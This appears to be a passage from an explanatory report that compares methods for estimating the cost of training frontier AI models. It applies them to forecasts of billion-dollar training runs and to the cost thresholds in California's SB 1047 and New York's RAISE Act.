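The gap also matters more for a group of systems than for one. If the errors in the 48 chip-price estimates were independent, they would mostly average out. The typical cost would be accurate to within about 26%, and a twofold difference between methods would be far too large to ignore. But some errors affect every system, such as a wrong replacement time, which shifts all the estimates by the same factor. Adding more systems doesn't reduce these errors.

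When the chip-hours used to train a single system are published, estimating its cost no longer requires the training compute or the utilisation, which removes two of the four sources of error. The chip price and the replacement time are still uncertain by a factor of two each, but the combined uncertainty falls from a factor of about 5 to 2.7.

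## What does the choice of method change in forecasts and legal thresholds?

Cottier used the cost estimates to forecast when a developer would first spend $233 billion on the computing for one training run. That is 1% of the United States' 2021 gross domestic product (GDP) of $23.32 trillion. Cottier took the limit from Cotra's 2020 report, which put maximum spending on a run at 1% of the richest country's GDP.

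### A training run costing 1% of GDP

The simplest forecast assumes that the cost of the most expensive run grows by the same factor every year:

year = starting year + log₁₀(limit / starting cost) / growth in orders of magnitude a year

Cottier started from Minerva, the most expensive system in the data, at $3.27 million in mid-2022. The limit is 4.85 orders of magnitude higher. At 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, the growth rate for all systems, the result is

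2022.5 + 4.85 / 0.49 ≈ 2032

with a 90% interval of 2031 to 2036. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the rate for large-scale systems, a run would not cost $233 billion until 2047, with an interval of 2035 to 2071.

Cottier called these naive extrapolations and also made a best guess. Combining the two growth rates gave 0.39, and at that rate a run would cost $200 billion by about 2035. For comparison, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had total revenue of $257.6 billion in 2021. Cottier thought a $200 billion run by 2035 was between 10% and 50% likely, and so lowered the rate by a quarter, to about 0.3. Cottier then settled on 0.2 after giving more weight to Cotra, who expected spending to grow slowly after 2025. Cottier acknowledges in Epoch AI's 2023 study that the size of both cuts was a matter of intuition.

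Cottier also raised the starting cost, which is the estimated cost of the most expensive run at the start of 2025. Extending the trend from Minerva gave $60 million. Correcting for biases in the estimates raised that to $200 million, and giving some weight to other people's higher estimates raised it to $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. A starting cost of $380 million and a growth rate of 0.2 give a forecast date of 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062.

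### How far a doubling moves the date

The chip-price method gives costs about twice as high as the trend method does. In the formula, doubling the starting cost brings the forecast date forward by log₁₀ 2 divided by the growth rate. The date moves forward by 0.301 / 0.49 = 0.61 years (about seven months) at the fast rate and by 0.301 / 0.2 = 1.5 years (eighteen months) at the slow rate.

| Starting cost in mid-2022 | Growth of 0.49 | Growth of 0.2 |
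|---|---|---|
| $3.27 million | 2032.4 | 2046.8 |
| Twice as much | 2031.8 | 2045.3 |
| Ten times as much | 2030.4 | 2041.8 |

A tenfold error in the starting cost moves the forecast date by two years at the faster growth rate and five at the slower one, while switching between the rates moves it by more than fourteen years. Both rates come from the same cost formula applied to different lists of systems, so the date depends far more on which systems the forecaster treats as typical than on the method used to price the chips.

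The choice of systems can reverse the effect of the method. For an average milestone system at the start of 2030, Cottier's fitted lines give $500 million by the trend method and $200 million by the chip-price method. The chip-price method gives higher estimates for individual systems but a lower forecast, because costs grew more slowly among the 48 systems it covers. The trend method would give about $110 million if applied to the same 48 systems.

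### Two other forecasts

Cotra's best guess was that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would then double every two years, or grow by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. Cotra knew that spending had been growing much faster, but expected the faster growth to last only until 2025. From about 2035, GDP growth would determine how fast spending grew.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published a much steeper projection in 2022. They assumed that training compute doubled every 3.4 months and that computation per dollar doubled every four years. Together, these rates imply that cost grows by about 1.0 orders of magnitude, or tenfold, each year. They put the most expensive run of 2021 at $450 million, which Cottier thought was at least ten times too high. At that pace,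 a single run would cost as much as the annual GDP of the United States by about 2027. Lohn and Musser used this projection to argue that the growth had to slow.

| Forecast | Starting cost | Growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Year a run costs $233 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier, all systems | $3.27 million, 2022 | 0.49 | 2032 |
| Cottier, large-scale systems | $3.27 million, 2022 | 0.2 | 2047 |
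| Cottier, best guess | $380 million, 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 |
| Cotra | $1 billion, 2025 | 0.15 | about 2041 |
| Lohn and Musser | $450 million, 2021 | 1.0 | about 2024 |

The last two dates come from putting the other forecasters' inputs into Cottier's formula, and Cotra's is based on the assumption that the doubling continues past 2035. Cotra's date is close to Cottier's best guess, but the closeness is weak evidence for either because Cottier lowered the growth rate partly out of deference to Cotra.

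Hardware prices explain little of the difference between Cottier's estimate of growth in training cost and Lohn and Musser's. Lohn and Musser use a doubling time of four years for computation per dollar, while Cottier uses about two and a half, and this adds only 0.05 orders of magnitude a year to their cost growth. Their faster growth in training compute adds about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

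### What the largest runs of 2025 cost

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which makes it a good test of the forecasts for the start of that year. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the rent, because there was better evidence for these than for the number of FLOP. The evidence on the cluster included satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

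- 40,000 to 100,000 H100s
- 90 to 165 days
- $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour

The geometric midpoints of the three ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour. Multiplying them gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. If the three errors are independent, the cost ranges from roughly $200 million to $750 million.

GPT-4.5's rental cost of $390 million is close to Cottier's best guess of $380 million and more than six times the $60 million from plain extrapolation, but neither comparison is like for like. The $60 million covers only the chips, at the average price trend. The best guess is easier to compare because Cottier's corrections allowed for energy, other hardware and cloud margins, at least on average. But it is in 2020 dollars, and American consumer prices rose by about a fifth between 2020 and 2024, so GPT-4.5 cost closer to $325 million in 2020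 dollars. Cottier's interval ran from $55 million to $1.5 billion, so the best guess was also this close partly by luck.

Estimating GPT-4.5's cost by the trend method too gives a fairer test of the plain extrapolation's $60 million. The H100's peak speed is about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Extended to February 2025, the 2022 trend line gives about 7.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, so a chip that fast should cost about $13,000. Over two years of use, that is $0.74 per chip-hour, or about $140 million for the run. By this estimate, the plain extrapolation was too low by a factor of 2.3, and Cottier's large-scale trend, which gave only about $10 million for 2025, was too low by a factor of fourteen.

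The same calculation works for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, although the estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI.

| | GPT-4.5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 185 million | 246 million |
| Trend method | $140 million | $160 million |
| Chip-price method, at $30,000 per H100 | $320 million | $420 million |
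| Rental method | $390 million | $490 million |

Epoch AI published only the rental figure for Grok 4 and the inputs for calculating GPT-4.5's. The other rows apply Cottier's two methods to Epoch AI's chip-hours. Those methods now differ by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.6, compared with an average of 1.8 in the 2023 data. The chip-price and rental methods differ much less, because H100s rented for only about $2 an hour.

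For Grok 4, Epoch AI also estimated the owner's cost from depreciation and electricity, and again got $490 million. In the 2024 study, by contrast, rental estimates were about double the owner's cost. Both Grok 4 estimates use the figure of 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement is not evidence that this figure is right.

### The billion-dollar run

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023, and applied their growth rate of 2.4-fold a year. Over 3.8 years the cost grows 28-fold, to $1.1 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained that year, seems to have cost less than half as much.

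With a month to go, published estimates are still well short of $1 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, in 2023 dollars with the hardware cost amortised. The record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, which implies roughly $400 million. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought it to about $740 million by July 2026.

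It is hard to tell whether costs have fallen behind the projection. Grok 4 had already reached about that level in mid-2025, so the chart shows little or no increase over the following year. Poleg notes that the database has cost estimates for only some models, so the chart would miss a more expensive run whose cost nobody has estimated.

Company spending suggests that the database is missing expensive runs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, a $1 billion run would use 2.5% of a year's spending. In 2024, GPT-4.5 used about 6% of OpenAI's computing budget of roughly $6.8 billion. Anthropic may now spend a larger share of its total on answering customers' requests, but it could still easily afford a billion-dollar run, and it would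 be surprising if no developer had carried one out.

华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, a short item on a Chinese financial news site, reports a much higher figure. In it, Jeetu Patel, president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, claims that training a frontier model now costs $3 billion to $5 billion. He gives no basis for the figure there, and Cisco sells equipment to AI data centres. The figure would be easier to believe if it covered a model's whole development. Final runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and applying that share to Grok 4's $490 million gives a total of $4.9 billion.

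Cottier's slow long-run growth rate now looks like the weakest part of the 2023 forecast. In *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, Cottier and Rahman (2024) found that costs for the largest models grew by about 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, more than twice as fast. At that rate, a forecast restarted from Grok 4, at $490 million in July 2025, reaches $233 billion in early or mid-2031. Starting from the trend method's $160 million instead delays the date by only about thirteen months. Either forecast would require a developer to spend about six times Anthropic's current annual computing budget on one run, so growth could easily slow first.

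### California's market price

A forecaster can report a range of dates, but a law that applies above a certain training cost has to specify how to measure that cost. California's legislature faced this choice in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and undergo audits.

The first versions of SB 1047 covered any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or expected to match what that much computing could achieve in 2024. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger Zvi, explains that legislators then limited the bill to models that both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Zvi thought this severely weakened the bill.

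The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), set the price at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training" and left the developer to assess this reasonably. From 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen with inflation. A separate test covered models made by further training a covered model, with thresholds of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

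The legislature chose the rental method, which avoided several problems that outside estimators face. A company that owned its chips would not have had to decide how fast they lost value, and Google would not have had to assign a purchase price to its TPUs. A secret discount would have changed the calculated cost only through its effect on the market average.

The bill's definition did not specify whether it meant on-demand prices or prices for long commitments, which can differ by more than a factor of two. It also did not specify whether advertised prices counted or only those in actual transactions. The developer would have made these choices and had an interest in the lowest price.

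Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed.

### A run on both sides of $100 million

Suppose a developer started a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s in early 2025, at 45% utilisation. Each chip would achieve about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the run would need 68.6 million chip-hours. Suppose also that the average market rent was $2 per chip-hour and the developer had negotiated a 30% discount.

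| Price used | Per chip-hour | Cost of the run | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market rent | $2.00 | $137 million | Yes |
| Negotiated rent | $1.40 | $96 million | No |
| Reported chip price of $30,000 | $1.71 | $117 million | Yes |
| Chip price with a 30% discount | $1.20 | $82 million | No |
| Average price trend | $0.74 | $51 million | No |

SB 1047 would have covered the model under the estimate in the first row. If the legislature had used the developer's actual spending instead, the bill would not have covered it, since any discount of more than 27% would have put the cost below the threshold. A difference between methods that moves a forecast by a few months would therefore have decided whether the law applied to this model.

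At the same utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 62 million H100-hours, which cost $100 million at a rent of $1.60 an hour. Above that rent, every H100 run that passed the compute test would also pass the cost test, so the cost test would make no difference. The $10 million test for further training would have been even less likely to matter, since 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $37 million at $2 an hour.

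The cost test would matter more as computing became cheaper. At $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $125 million in early 2025. If computation per dollar improves by 32% a year, the rate in the 2022 trend line, the same computation will cost about $31 million in early 2030, and a training run will need about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to cost $100 million. At 49% a year, the rate in Epoch AI's sales-weighted data, it will need about 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The average price trend therefore strongly affects how many models such a law would cover in the long run, even though the law uses rental prices. In the short run, rents can rise. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would cost about $171 million.

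### New York drops the dollar test

New York's legislature passed a similar cost test in June 2025 as part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original version, which covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, as well as models trained to imitate them. A "large developer" was a company that had spent more than $5 million on one such model and more than $100 million on such models in total.

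Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. In an accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She does not mention the cost test in the quoted passage. The amendments brought the act closer to a law California passed after the veto of SB 1047. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

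The official text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article and contains no threshold for training cost. It now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after the original run. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

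A developer no longer has to choose a price for computing to find out whether the act applies, because it only needs to know its operation count and revenue. But without a cost test, the number of covered models will grow quickly as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

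The revenue test exempts small companies from the strictest rules, but revenue is a poor substitute for training cost. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars could spend $1 billion on a training run before it had any customers. The original cost test would have counted it as a large developer. The amended act would not, though the start-up would still have to publish basic information about its model and report serious safety incidents.
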